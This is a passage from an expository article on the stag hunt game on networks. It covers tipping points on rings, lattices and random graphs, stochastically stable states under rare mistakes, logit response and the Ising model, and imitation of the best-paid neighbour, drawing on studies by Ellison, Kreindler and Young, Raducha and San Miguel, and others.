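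This stretch is equally hard to form however long the rest of the ring is, so above a threshold length, the lifetime of the risk-dominated state stops growing exponentially with the size of the ring. Leaving the risk-dominant state requires almost the entire ring to change, so the lifetime of that state keeps growing. If h = 0.6, for example, a local cluster of hare hunters is enough to turn a long all-stag ring to hare, while a long all-hare ring is practically permanent.

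For the simple game with rare mistakes, the threshold length in So and colleagues' units is about

2π/√(wh(1 − h)).

Multiplying this by the square root of the ratio of the exchange rate to the updating rate converts it to a number of patches. Quadrupling the exchange rate therefore doubles the maximum length of a ring that still behaves as if it were well-mixed. In one of their simulations, with 40 players per patch, the threshold was about 71 patches. A ring of 35 patches switched almost all at once, while on a ring of 140 the switch began in a small stretch and spread.

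They calculated the lifetimes for this one model but expect other update rules to behave similarly, as long as the game stays bistable. The simple comparison doesn't always hold when mistakes are more common in one direction, because the state that lasts longer on a short ring may not last longer on a long one.

### Why random graphs keep their tipping points

A cubic lattice and a random graph can both give each player six neighbours, but distances between players are much longer on the lattice. With a million players, two players on the random graph are typically about nine steps apart. On a 100 × 100 × 100 lattice, they can be 150 steps apart even if opposite faces are connected. Random copying therefore mixes the whole random graph long before a weak game has much effect, so no region keeps its own mix of strategies.

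In *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, Yu-Ting Chen proved that death-birth updating leads to a replicator equation for the overall shares on many large finite networks, including random regular graphs. The result requires w to be far below 1 and far above 1/N, as in Ohtsuki and Nowak's analysis. The equation has no smoothing term, so if it has a tipping point, the starting share still determines the winner. Chen's theorem does not give explicit constants for random regular graphs and general payoffs, but the death-birth formula that Cassese restates for large regular graphs with few loops gives an approximate tipping point.

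For six neighbours and h = 0.55, the comparison is:

| Update rule | Large random regular graph | Infinite cubic lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | Tipping point near 0.575 | Hare wins |
| Death-birth | Tipping point near 0.457 | Stag wins |

Under death-birth updating, if 30% of the players hunt stag at the start, stag should die out on the random graph but take over the infinite lattice. The two networks have similar local effects, but the outcomes differ because distant regions can evolve separately on the lattice and not on the random graph.

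The contrast also appears under best response, without any assumption of weak selection. Suppose everyone in a large random graph has four neighbours and h lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Short loops are rare, so the graph around most players looks like a tree, and any finite cluster in a tree has tips with only one neighbour inside the cluster. A stag hunter at a tip has one stag-hunting neighbour out of four and goes back to hare. Players just outside the cluster have at most one stag-hunting neighbour each, so they never join. The cluster dies out from its tips inwards, although stag is risk-dominant. On the square grid, a 2 × 2 block survives because its four members form a loop and so have no tips.

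Stag can still take over the random graph if enough players hunt it at the start, but a small share will not do. Suppose, generously, that stag hunters never give up. Let y be the probability that a hare hunter's neighbour never takes up stag while that hare hunter holds out. The neighbour must itself start with hare, and at most one of its three other neighbours may ever hunt stag, so

y = (1 − p)(3y² − 2y³).

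For p up to 1/9, this equation has a solution between 0 and 1, and a large part of the population keeps hunting hare. Real stag hunters do give up, so they need a share higher than 1/9. On the infinite square grid, with the same number of neighbours and the same rule, any positive share is enough.

A finite lattice can resemble either case, depending on its size. The threshold-length calculation of So and colleagues, applied to Durrett's equation for death-birth updating on the cubic lattice with h = 0.55 and w = 0.01, gives about 90 players along each side, or some 700,000 in all. On a smaller lattice, copying evens out the regions before the game can make them diverge, and the outcome depends on whether the overall share of stag hunters is above a tipping point near 0.44, much as on a random graph. On a much larger lattice, a front can form and stag can win from a lower share, but only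 after a cluster of critical size has appeared. A simulation that scatters a few stag hunters at random may therefore end in all-hare even where the infinite lattice favours stag. A more direct test is to start with a wide band of stag hunters next to a wide band of hare hunters and watch which way the boundary moves.

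## Rare mistakes and long-run selection on networks

If a finite network starts without a cluster large enough to grow, players who always choose the best response settle into some arrangement and stay there. But real players sometimes err or experiment. If every player has a small chance of choosing the worse strategy, no arrangement lasts forever, because a run of mistakes can carry the population from any state to any other. In the long run, a population playing the stag hunt usually spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant state, but how long it takes to get there varies enormously with who plays whom.

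### Counting mistakes

Let ε be the chance that a player who revises picks the worse strategy. As long as ε is positive, the share of time the population spends in each state settles to a fixed value, whatever the starting state. A state is stochastically stable if this share approaches a positive value as ε goes to zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the definition in 1990.

When all-stag and all-hare are the only states that persist without mistakes, the stochastically stable state is the one that takes more mistakes to leave. Hauert and Miękisz explain that a transition needing at least m mistakes has a probability of order ε to the power m, so when mistakes are rare, the transition that needs more of them is much less likely.

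Suppose ten hunters with h = 0.6 all play one another in each round. Every hunter then adopts the strategy that earned more on average, or the other one with probability ε. A stag hunter's average payoff is the share of stag hunters among the other nine. This exceeds the hare payoff of 0.6 only if there are at least seven stag hunters, since it is 6/9 with seven and 5/9 with six. Leaving all-hare therefore takes seven mistakes in the same round, and leaving all-stag takes four.

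If ε is 1%, four or more mistakes happen in the same round about once in 500,000 rounds, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. The population spends roughly 1.7 million times as long hunting hare as hunting stag, and the ratio grows like 1/ε³ as mistakes become rarer. The 1993 proof by Kandori, Mailath and Rob covers populations of this kind, and Young's proof covers players who respond to an incomplete sample of past rounds.

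The count treats all mistakes as equally likely, and the result depends on this assumption. If hunters in a mostly stag-hunting population erred with probability ε² instead of ε, the probability of the four mistakes would be of order ε⁸ and that of the seven would be of order ε⁷, so all-stag would be the stable state. Newton and Angus (2013), in *Coalitions, tipping points and the speed of evolution*, recall that James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved a general version in 1996, showing that suitable mistake rates can select any state that is stable without mistakes if the rates may depend on the state.

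### Ellison's ring

Glenn Ellison (1993) placed the players on a ring. Suppose each player has one neighbour on either side, players revise one at a time, and h is above 1/2. A player who revises then hunts hare if at least one neighbour does. As on the infinite line, two adjacent hare hunters on a ring of stag hunters therefore keep hunting hare, and their block grows until it covers the ring, without any further mistakes.

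A single mistake is usually enough. The new hare hunter goes back to stag if he revises before either neighbour does, but two times out of three a neighbour revises first and joins him.

Returning from all-hare to all-stag takes many more mistakes. A hare hunter switches to stag only if both neighbours hunt it, so two adjacent hare hunters never switch unless one of them makes a mistake. At least every second player on the ring must therefore take up stag by mistake. On a ring of 100 players, leaving all-hare takes 50 mistakes and leaving all-stag takes one. In the earlier well-mixed example with 100 hunters and h = 0.6, the numbers were about 60 and 40.

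Both populations end up hunting hare, but the well-mixed one takes far longer. If ε is 1%, it needs about 10⁵⁰ revisions per player to leave all-stag. On the ring, mistakes keep taking hold in different places, and each starts a block of hare hunters that grows by about one player per revision in each direction, so half of the players hunt hare after roughly ten revisions each. A longer ring has proportionally more places where a block can start, so the wait does not grow with its length. Even if ε falls to one in a million, the ring still needs only about 1,000 revisions per player.

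On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, hare hunting needs further mistakes to keep spreading. Newton and Angus show this for a coordination game with the same best replies as the stag hunt. If h lies between 1/2 and 3/4, two mistakes on a diagonal can produce a 2 × 2 block of hare hunters. The block cannot grow unaided, but one more mistake beside its edge lets hare hunting spread along that side, and later mistakes can enlarge the block in the same way. The wait for the initial pair is of order 1/ε² and each later wait is of order 1/ε, so when mistakes are rare, most of the time is spent waiting for the initial pair.

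### Logit response and the Ising model

In Ellison's model a player surrounded by stag hunters errs as often as one who is nearly indifferent. Lawrence Blume (1993) studied players on a lattice who use logit response, under which costly mistakes are rarer. If n of a player's k neighbours hunt stag, he gains n − kh in total by hunting stag instead of hare, and he chooses stag with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−(n − kh)/η]),

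where η is the noise level. As η goes to zero, this becomes the best response.

The long-run behaviour has an exact solution because all the players in effect climb the same hill. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, gives the function for a model that includes this game on any network:

V = (number of links between two stag hunters) − h × (sum of the degrees of all stag hunters).

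When a player switches from hare to stag, V changes by n − kh, which is exactly his own gain. A game with such a function is a potential game, and V is its potential. Szabó and Fáth stress that this is unusual, since in most games each player maximises a different function.

If players revise one at a time by logit response, the long-run probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp(V/η), called the Gibbs distribution in physics. Miękisz gives Young's proof. When two arrangements differ in one player's choice, the odds of moving from the first to the second, relative to moving back, are exp(ΔV/η), where ΔV is the second's potential minus the first's. The ratio of their Gibbs probabilities is the same, so moves in the two directions balance for every such pair and the distribution does not change.

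The potential V of an arrangement is the sum of contributions from its links. A link between two hare hunters contributes 0, a mixed link −h, and a link between two stag hunters 1 − 2h. If h is above 1/2, each link contributes most when it joins two hare hunters, so all-hare has the highest potential. If h is below 1/2, all-stag does. So under logit response with vanishing noise, everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy almost all the time on every connected network. On a 10 × 10 grid with opposite edges joined and h = 0.6, the potential is 0 for all-hare and −40 for all-stag. At η = 0.5, all-hare is e⁸⁰ times as likely. The players' total payoff is higher in all-stag, but V doesn't depend on total payoff.

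The same formula describes the Ising model of magnetism, in which each site of a lattice holds an atom whose magnetic moment points up or down. Neighbouring moments tend to align, an external field favours one direction, and heat causes random flips. If stag is "up" and hare is "down", η corresponds to temperature and the field on each player is k(1 − 2h)/4. The field is zero at h = 1/2 and otherwise favours the risk-dominant strategy.

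A finite lattice always has exactly one long-run distribution. For an infinite lattice, results on the Ising model give the following answer:

- If h differs from 1/2, there is one distribution at every noise level. When noise is low, nearly everyone in it uses the risk-dominant strategy.
- If h is exactly 1/2 and noise is below a critical level, a lattice of two or more dimensions has two spatially uniform distributions, one mostly stag and one mostly hare, along with mixtures of them.
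- If h is exactly 1/2 and noise is above that level, there is one distribution with equal shares on average. On a line this is true at any positive noise level.

Lars Onsager's solution of the square-grid model (1944) gives a critical η of about 0.57. At that level, a player whose four neighbours all agree goes against them about 3% of the time. By contrast, an infinite regular tree with at least three neighbours per player has more than one distribution at low noise for a whole range of h around 1/2, much as large random graphs keep their tipping points.

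On a large lattice, nearly everyone hunts hare, but practically never everyone. With h = 0.6 and η = 0.5, a player whose four neighbours hunt hare still picks stag about 0.8% of the time, so a lattice of a million players contains about 8,000 stag hunters at any moment. Miękisz therefore distinguishes the stability of a single state from the stability of that state together with its small disturbances. He gives three-strategy games in which the two differ, so that the strategy selected as noise vanishes on a lattice of fixed size can be almost absent from a very large lattice at a low but fixed noise level.

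### When mistakes are common

Low noise concentrates the population on one of the two uniform states, but high noise can remove the tipping point. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, analysed this high-noise effect for logit response in a well-mixed population.

Let y be the share of hare hunters and f(y) the chance that a player who revises chooses hare. The population rests where f(y) = y. At low noise there are three such points: one near all-stag, one near all-hare, and a tipping point between them. More noise raises f(y) when y is small, since players surrounded by stag hunters choose hare by mistake more often. If hare is risk-dominant, the resting point near all-stag and the tipping point meet and disappear at a critical noise level. Above that level, the population drifts from all-stag to the one remaining resting point without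 needing an unlikely run of mistakes, in a time that does not grow with the number of players. Below it, the time grows exponentially with the number of players.

Kreindler and Young call the transition fast when the expected time stays bounded however large the population is. Let β be (1 − h)/η, where η now applies to the average payoff per game. A player surrounded by stag hunters hunts hare by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^β). For h above 1/2 and β above 2, their sufficient condition for a fast takeover by hare is

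(2h − 1)/(1 − h) > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2,

where e is about 2.718. For β up to 2, every h above 1/2 is enough. In terms of error rates:

| Chance of hunting hare when all others hunt stag | Hare takes over fast if h is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.52 |
| 12% or more | 0.50 |

With h = 0.6, an error rate of about 6.3% satisfies the condition, and about 98% of the population ends up hunting hare. An error rate of 30% also gives only one resting point, with 61% hunting hare and 39% hunting stag. That much noise removes both the dependence on the starting state and most of the coordination.

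For error rates of about 5%, Kreindler and Young put typical waits at 20 to 50 revisions per player, similar to those Ellison found with local interaction. So a well-mixed population can change quickly if players err often enough. The mathematics is the same if players always choose what is best for them but have different, fixed private tastes for stag and hare.

Limited information can also make mistakes unnecessary. Kreindler and Young cite a result of William Sandholm (2001) about players who respond to a random sample of others. Suppose each player looks at two people and h is above 1/2. He hunts hare if at least one of the two does, which has probability

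1 − (1 − y)² = y + y(1 − y).

This is larger than y for every mixed population, so hare spreads from any positive share even though everyone can meet everyone.

### Which networks are enough for risk dominance

Logit response selects the risk-dominant strategy on every network, but a model with equally likely mistakes may not. Suppose each player has three neighbours and h = 0.6. Stag is then the best response if at least two neighbours hunt stag, and hare is otherwise, so each player follows the majority of their neighbours. This rule treats the two strategies alike, so all-stag and all-hare are equally likely in the long run, although hare is risk-dominant. They are equally likely for every h between 1/3 and 2/3.

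In 2010 Marcin Peski proved a condition that rules such ties out on general networks, as reported by Opolot, in *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games*. In the simple stag hunt, all-hare is the only stochastically stable state if

h ≥ ½(1 + 1/d),

where d is the smallest odd degree in the network. This gives 0.67 if some player has three neighbours, 0.6 if the smallest odd degree is five, and 0.57 if it is seven. If all degrees are even, the extra term drops out and any h above 1/2 is enough. Odd degrees matter because a player with three neighbours can never see an even split. The condition ensures that hare is a best response for him even if only one of the three hunts it.

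A mirror argument explains much of this. Suppose a sequence of mistakes and best responses leads from all-hare to all-stag, and exchange the two strategies throughout. Whenever a player in the original sequence switches to stag as a best response, more than half of his neighbours hunt stag. In the mirrored sequence more than half hunt hare, so switching to hare is also a best response. Getting from all-stag to all-hare therefore never takes more mistakes than the reverse. Peski's condition adds a strict advantage for hare, which the mirror argument does not establish.

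Opolot studies rings on which players have more than two neighbours, including odd numbers. If a strategy can spread from a small tight-knit group to everyone, establishing it takes at most as many mistakes as the group has members. The number needed to dislodge it depends on the network's diameter, which is the longest of the shortest paths between any two players. On a long enough ring, the strategy is therefore the only stable one.

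### When luck decides who meets whom

In the ten-hunter example everyone played everyone, so payoffs reflected the exact mix of strategies. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo (1996) instead paired the players at random once per round, again letting them adopt the strategy with the higher average payoff. With ten hunters and h = 0.6, two who take up stag by mistake may meet each other. Both then earn 1, stag has the higher average, and everyone can switch to it. Two mistakes are not enough to move everyone from stag to hare. Even if both hare hunters meet stag hunters, the other six stag hunters meet each other, and the average for stag is 6/8. With three hare hunters, all paired with stag hunters, the average falls to 4/7, which is below 0.6.

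All-stag is therefore stochastically stable, although hare is risk-dominant. Robson and Vega-Redondo proved this for all sufficiently large populations. But Miękisz showed that the order of the limits matters. If the mistake rate is fixed at a low level and the population grows, with players revising one at a time, hare is selected instead, because lucky pairings have little effect on a strategy's average payoff when many players use it.

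Hauert and Miękisz studied a case closer to a network. In every step, chance arranges the players on a new random graph with k neighbours each. A player compares payoffs with one neighbour, and the better-paid strategy replaces the other however small the difference, except by mistake. For k = 4, their argument gives these minimum numbers of mistakes:

| | h below 1/4 | h between 1/4 and 1/2 | h between 1/2 and 3/4 |
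|---|---|---|---|
| From all-hare to all-stag | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| From all-stag to all-hare | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Stochastically stable | All-stag | Both | All-hare |

The thresholds come from the most favourable meetings for stag hunters. With only two stag hunters, one of them can earn at most 1, by meeting the other. A hare hunter earns 4h, so a third player can switch to stag without a mistake only if h is below 1/4. With three stag hunters, one can meet both others and earn 2, which is more than 4h if h is below 1/2. At h = 0.4, stag is both risk-dominant and efficient, but all-hare is also stochastically stable.

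Their numerical results for 100 players and a mistake rate of 0.001 agree with this: stag hunters average half the population in the middle range. But when players could compare payoffs with anyone in the population instead of only a current neighbour, the theoretical thresholds stayed the same, yet everyone hunted stag almost all the time throughout that range. The lucky meetings that help stag then have a probability of order 1/N², while those that help hare have one of order 1/N³. Counting mistakes does not capture this difference, because it treats N as fixed while ε vanishes. Hauert and Miękisz conclude that the zero-noise limit is "fickle" and may be of limited use in modelling.

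### Coalitions and attitudes to risk

So far each player has revised alone. Newton and Angus let small groups of linked players switch together whenever none of them loses by it. They apply this to a network of cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else in the group and to one outsider. If players revise alone, all-hare is the stable state for h above 1/2. With coalitions of up to eight players and h = 0.75, they find the following pattern in every stochastically stable state:

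- Cliques of 18 or more hunt hare.
- Cliques of nine or ten hunt stag.
- Cliques of five to eight hunt stag, even next to hare hunters.
- Cliques of three hunt stag if all their outside neighbours do, and hare otherwise.

On a network that contains both large and medium-sized cliques, only mixed states are stable. In a clique of m stag hunters, about (1 − h)m must switch to hare by mistake before the rest prefer hare. Returning to stag would take about hm mistakes, but a coalition of c players switching together can replace c of them. Stag therefore has the advantage if m is below roughly c/(2h − 1), which is 16 in this example. Near that size, the outside neighbours can decide the outcome. Very small cliques have a different problem, because the link to an outsider makes up a larger part of each member's payoff. Newton and Angus read this as an argument for teams that are neither too large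 nor too small.

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, keep individual revision but change how players value a gamble. In their model, a player with risk parameter b values an uncertain payoff X at (1/b) · log E[exp(bX)], where E denotes the average. A positive b gives more weight to good outcomes and a negative b to bad ones. As b approaches zero, the value becomes the ordinary average. For the simple stag hunt in a well-mixed population, the tipping point becomes

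x* = (e^(bh) − 1)/(e^b − 1).

With h = 0.6, x* is 0.71 for b = −1, 0.6 for b = 0 and 0.36 for b = 2. If mistakes are equally likely and the population is large, all-stag is stochastically stable when x* is below one half, which requires b above about 0.82. A player with b at this cutoff is indifferent between a certain hare and an even chance of a share in the stag. The selected strategy is therefore still the better reply at even odds, judged by the players' own valuation of the gamble. Under logit response, the cutoff for b is about 1.23.

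Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such a cutoff exists whenever one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, as in every stag hunt. An equilibrium with both advantages is selected whatever the players' attitude to risk.

### Does the long run arrive?

A common objection to stochastic stability is that the long run may never come. In the well-mixed example with 100 hunters, all-stag is not stochastically stable, but a population that starts there would remain there for longer than any real society lasts. Newton and Angus add that the network is unlikely to stay fixed over very long waits. An innovation may also become obsolete before it spreads.

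Local interaction answers the objection in some cases. In a small, close-knit group, a few mistakes are enough to establish the risk-dominant strategy, and the members' ties to each other then sustain it even if outsiders play the other strategy. Since this can happen in many groups at once, the wait does not depend on the size of the population. Ellison proved this for rings, and Young extended it to other networks made up of such groups.

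The speed of selection depends on the network, however. According to Kreindler and Young, Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi (2010) found that under logit response with very low noise, local clusters speed up selection, while selection on random networks is slow. Adding distant links to a mostly local network slows selection. These effects are reversed for the spread of a disease, because one contact is enough for an infection, whereas a player switches only after several neighbours have.

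Newton and Angus prove a similar result for equally likely mistakes on random regular graphs. If h lies between 1/2 and 1 − 1/k, the number of mistakes needed to turn all-stag into all-hare grows without bound as the graph gets larger. Coalitions don't change this unless they grow with the population.

Coalitions can even lengthen the wait for the better convention on a lattice. Newton and Angus simulated two conventions competing on a square grid, with a payoff of zero for a mismatch. When the better convention's payoff was 1.1 times the other's, it took over after an average of about 72,000 steps if players revised individually and more than 200,000 if coalitions of up to four could revise together. The wait was longer with coalitions because pairs of early adopters gained by switching back together. When the better convention's payoff was twice the other's, coalitions cut the wait to about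 1,300 steps. In the stag hunt, coalitions do not slow the spread of stag in this way, because anyone who would gain by returning to hare with others would also gain by returning alone.

Dall'Asta examined random graphs on which players have different thresholds for hunting stag. On these graphs, the population can fail to reach full coordination even when it is stochastically stable. The number of other equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players, and at low noise the population gets trapped in one of them, where only some players hunt stag.

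## Copying the best-paid neighbour

Players who choose best responses ignore their neighbours' payoffs, so hare hunters who use this rule can remain beside a successful cluster of stag hunters indefinitely without joining it. Under unconditional imitation, players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff if it exceeds their own. In a stag hunt, the highest payoffs go to stag hunters whose neighbours all hunt stag, since they get R from every game. Imitators who can see such players, or players almost as well placed, may switch to stag where a best responder would not.

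### One boundary under two rules

Suppose the players sit on a square grid with four neighbours each, and h = 0.6. Everyone to the left of a straight vertical line hunts stag and everyone to the right hunts hare. The total payoffs from four games are:

| Player | Stag-hunting neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunter in the second column from the line | 4 | 4 |
| Stag hunter at the line | 3 | 3 |
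| Hare hunter at the line | 1 | 2.4 |
| Hare hunter in the second column from the line | 0 | 2.4 |

Under best response, the stag hunter at the boundary gets 3 from stag and would get 2.4 from hare, so he keeps hunting stag. The hare hunter facing him would get only 1 from stag, so he keeps hunting hare, and the boundary does not move.

Under unconditional imitation, the same hare hunter sees a neighbour earning 3, more than his own 2.4, and switches to stag. The rest of his column does the same, so the boundary advances. Both rules involve comparing 3 with 4h. When 3 is larger, a stag hunter at the boundary stays with stag under best response, while under imitation the hare hunter next to him also switches to it. A straight boundary is therefore frozen under best response for every h between 1/4 and 3/4, but under imitation stag advances for every h below 3/4.

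Hare never advances across this line under imitation, however valuable a hare is, because the stag hunter at the line always has a neighbour behind him who earns 4, and no hare hunter can earn more than 4h. The argument works on any regular graph. A stag hunter whose neighbours all hunt stag earns kR, the most that anyone can earn, so without mistakes he and all his neighbours hunt stag for ever. On a random graph, small clusters of stag-hunting best responders died out from their tips inwards. An imitator at the tip keeps hunting stag if his one stag-hunting neighbour has only stag-hunting neighbours.

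A group of stag hunters can survive without growing. Along a diagonal boundary on the same grid, each outermost stag hunter has only two stag-hunting neighbours, so stag hunting spreads only if h is below 1/2. At h = 0.6, a 3 × 3 block of stag hunters gains one player in the middle of each side, forming a diamond of 13, and then stops growing.

Imitators respond to efficiency even when best replies stay the same. Adding a bonus of 1 for meeting a hare hunter gives R = 1, S = 1, T = 0.6 and P = 1.6, which makes all-hare the efficient outcome. Best responders at the straight line still do not switch. But a hare hunter at the line now earns 5.4, while the best-paid stag hunter earns 4, so imitators hunting stag at the line switch to hare.

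### Random graphs and the critical connectivity

Simulations in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (Raducha and San Miguel, 2022) indicate how many neighbours players can have before this advantage disappears. Raducha and San Miguel used random regular graphs of 1,000 players with 8, 32, 128 or 999 neighbours each. The graph with 999 is complete, meaning everyone is linked to everyone. They checked some results with 10,000 players. Each player started with stag or hare with equal probability, and players then revised their choices one at a time, without mistakes.

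They set R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S below 0 and T below 1. Adding a constant to all payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number changes nothing under their rules, so this covers every two-strategy coordination game in which one equilibrium is better than the other. On this scale, the simple stag hunt has T = 0 and S = −h/(1 − h), which is −1.5 for h = 0.6.

They compared unconditional imitation with best response and with the replicator rule, under which a player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Under best response and the replicator rule, the winning strategy changed from stag to hare at exactly the point where risk dominance does, T = S + 1, whatever the network's degree or size. But because every run started near 50% stag, the simulations show only whether the tipping point is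 above or below one half. They could not have detected a shift like the one from 0.6 to 0.63 under weak-selection birth-death updating with eight neighbours.

Under unconditional imitation, stag also won in many games where hare is risk-dominant. The fewer neighbours players had, the more such games there were. Each such game has a critical connectivity, the number of neighbours per player below which the population coordinates on stag and above which it coordinates on hare. This number is lower when stag is riskier.

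Raducha and San Miguel measured the relation most closely for games with T = −1, which are coordination games but not stag hunts as defined here. On a complete graph, the efficient strategy wins these games down to S = −2, where risk dominance changes. On sparser graphs, it wins down to a lower threshold. For up to about 250 neighbours, the absolute value of this threshold is proportional to k to the power −0.17, where k is the number of neighbours, so each doubling of k reduces it by about 11%.

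A calculation for the simple game shows where the effect comes from. Suppose half of the players on a large random graph hunt stag, placed at random, and h = 0.6. At the first revision, unconditional imitation would have these effects:

| Neighbours | Hare hunters who would switch to stag | Stag hunters who would switch to hare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62% | 9% |
| 32 | 70% | 9% |
| 128 | 49% | 34% |
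| 500 | under 1% | over 99% |

With eight neighbours, every hare hunter earns 4.8. The average stag hunter earns only about 4, but some have five or more stag-hunting neighbours and earn at least 5. Most players have at least one such stag hunter next to them, and under unconditional imitation the lower payoffs of other stag hunters don't affect their choice. The rule favours the strategy whose payoffs vary more, which in the simple game is always stag. Under best response from the same start, only 36% of the hare hunters would switch to stag, and 64% of the stag hunters would switch to hare.

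With 500 neighbours, a stag hunter needs more than 300 stag-hunting neighbours to earn more than a hare hunter. That is over four standard deviations above the average of 250, so almost nobody sees such a player. In a complete graph the variation disappears, because everyone has the same neighbours apart from himself. All stag hunters then earn the same, and the best-paid player is one who uses the strategy that pays more against the whole population. Copying him amounts to choosing a best response, so the tipping point is again h.

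Having too few neighbours can prevent full coordination. In a game where both equilibria give a payoff of 1 and a mismatch gives 0, best response and the replicator rule could bring 1,000 players to full coordination with as few as four neighbours each. Under unconditional imitation, runs did not clearly favour one strategy until players had nine neighbours, and some still froze in a mixture of strategies at 60. The number of neighbours at which coordination begins rises slowly with population size, and Raducha and San Miguel fitted this increase with both a logarithm and a power law with an exponent of about 0.1. In games where one equilibrium was better and players had fewer than eight neighbours, they found either coordination on the efficient strategy or no full coordination.

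### Lattices with triangles

On a lattice, a player's neighbours may also be neighbours of each other. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested how much this matters by comparing lattices with random graphs of the same degree. They used 10,000 players and three lattices: a square grid with four neighbours per player, a triangular grid with six, and a square grid with eight, counting diagonals. Their stag hunts have R = 1, P = 0, S between −1 and 0, and T between 0 and 1, and hare is risk-dominant in half of them. Half the players hunted stag at the start.

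The clustering coefficient, the chance that two neighbours of a player are linked to each other, is 0 on the four-neighbour grid, 0.40 on the triangular grid and about 0.43 on the grid with diagonals. Roca and colleagues found the following effects on the stag hunt:

| Update rule | Random graphs | Four-neighbour grid | Lattices with six or eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator rule | Small gain for stag, fading with degree | Slightly larger gain | Large gain |
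| Proportional imitation | Very small effect | Very small effect | Modest gain for stag |
| Unconditional imitation | Clear gain for stag | Much as on random graphs | Stag wins almost every game |

A variant of the replicator rule in which players check all their neighbours at once gave nearly the same results as the original. Under pairwise comparison, the lattice had less influence when payoffs had a weaker effect on copying. The study did not include best response.

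More neighbours thus weaken stag's advantage on random graphs under the replicator rule, but strengthen it on lattices if the added links form triangles. Roca and colleagues explain the difference by noting that, on a lattice with triangles, a hare hunter who copies a successful stag hunter is also linked to some of that player's neighbours, most of whom hunt stag too. On the grid with diagonals, a player who switches beside a straight boundary between stag and hare hunters starts with three stag-hunting neighbours. On a random graph where each player has eight neighbours, he can be sure of only one, the player he copied.

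To check this, they randomly reconnected about 1% of the links, which greatly shortens distances between players but leaves most triangles in place. The outcomes hardly changed, but the population reached them faster.

Under unconditional imitation, the straight edge again gives the main dividing line. On the grid with diagonals, a stag hunter at the edge has five stag-hunting and three hare-hunting neighbours and earns 5 + 3S. The hare hunter opposite earns 3T, so stag advances if T − S < 5/3. This condition fails only for a corner of the range studied, containing about 6% of the games. On the triangular grid the condition is T − S < 2, which every game in the range meets. In the simple stag hunt, the two conditions become h < 5/8 and h < 2/3.

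On the grid with diagonals, unlike the four-neighbour grid, a small cluster of stag hunters is enough for stag to spread. A 3 × 3 block, or even a 2 × 3 block, grows whenever a straight edge advances. Almost any random start contains such a block, so the line between games where stag takes over and games where hare does stayed in the same place whether the starting share of stag hunters was a third, a half or two thirds. Under the replicator rule, the line moved with the starting share. For a game with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the tipping point in a well-mixed population is a stag share of 0.65. On this grid, stag took over from a starting share of one half under the replicator rule and one third under unconditional imitation.

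These results contradict earlier simulations by Christoph Hauert, in which the lattice seemed to reduce the effect of the starting share without consistently helping stag. Roca and colleagues object that those runs lasted only 48 steps. They found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps, because clusters of stag hunters can take a long time to fill the lattice when the two strategies are closely matched.

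### Why more neighbours can help on a ring

Ellison's ring was the standard example of local interaction leading to the risk-dominant equilibrium, but his players chose best responses. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006), in *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, kept the ring and the rare mistakes but had players copy their best-paid neighbour. They found that the efficient equilibrium can then be the only one selected in the long run, provided that players interact with more than their immediate neighbours but not with everyone.

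Suppose each player has k neighbours, half on each side, and k adjacent players take up stag by mistake. The two in the middle have k − 1 stag-hunting neighbours each. The first hare hunter beyond either end of the block is just close enough to see one of them. He earns kh himself, so he switches if

k − 1 > kh, or h < 1 − 1/k.

The block then grows until it covers the ring. With h = 0.6, this happens when k is at least 4. Establishing stag therefore takes at most k mistakes. Dislodging it requires breaking up every block of k stag hunters, which takes about N/k mistakes on a ring of N players. If N is larger than k², stag is easier to establish than to dislodge.

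With two neighbours each, the outcome is the opposite, and hare wins in the long run. A lone hare hunter in a ring of stag hunters earns 1.2, while the stag hunters beside him earn 1, so he has no reason to copy them. They keep hunting stag because their other neighbours still earn 2. Mistaken switches to hare can therefore accumulate one at a time. Two adjacent stag hunters in a ring of hare hunters earn only 1 each and soon go back to hare.

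So as the degree rises from two neighbours to the whole population, the ring selects first the risk-dominant outcome, then the efficient one, then the risk-dominant one again. On the random graphs of Raducha and San Miguel, a higher degree made stag less likely once players coordinated at all. Their players made no mistakes, and the networks also differ in how far players can see across a boundary between stag and hare hunters. On a ring, a hare hunter at the boundary sees further into a block of stag hunters when he has more neighbours, and the furthest stag hunter he sees has only one hare-hunting neighbour. On the two-dimensional lattices, a hare hunter at a straight edge sees only the outermost row of the block, however large the block is.

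### Seeing further than one plays

In *Contagion and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008) study players on an arbitrary network who play only their immediate neighbours but also learn how some players further away are doing. If interaction is not too global and information travels far enough, only the efficient strategy can spread from a small group to everyone.

The permanent groups of stag hunters described above explain why. The player at the centre of such a group earns the maximum, k, but hare hunters just outside it can see only his lower-paid neighbours. If they can see one step further, they see him too and copy him. Once they switch, other players have only stag hunters as neighbours, and hare hunters further out can see those players. This works for every h below 1, because k then exceeds kh. On a ring, one player and his neighbours form a group of k + 1, so stag is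 the only long-run outcome if there are more than (k + 1)² players.

These are results about vanishing mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations with mistake rates between 1% and 10%, on rings of 20 to 60 players. The game had R = 1, S = 0, T = 0.5 and P = 0.7, so the second strategy was risk-dominant and the first was efficient. They varied how many neighbours a player might play, how many he could observe and how often neighbours actually met. Of the time the population spent in a uniform state, this share went to the efficient one:

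| Condition | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
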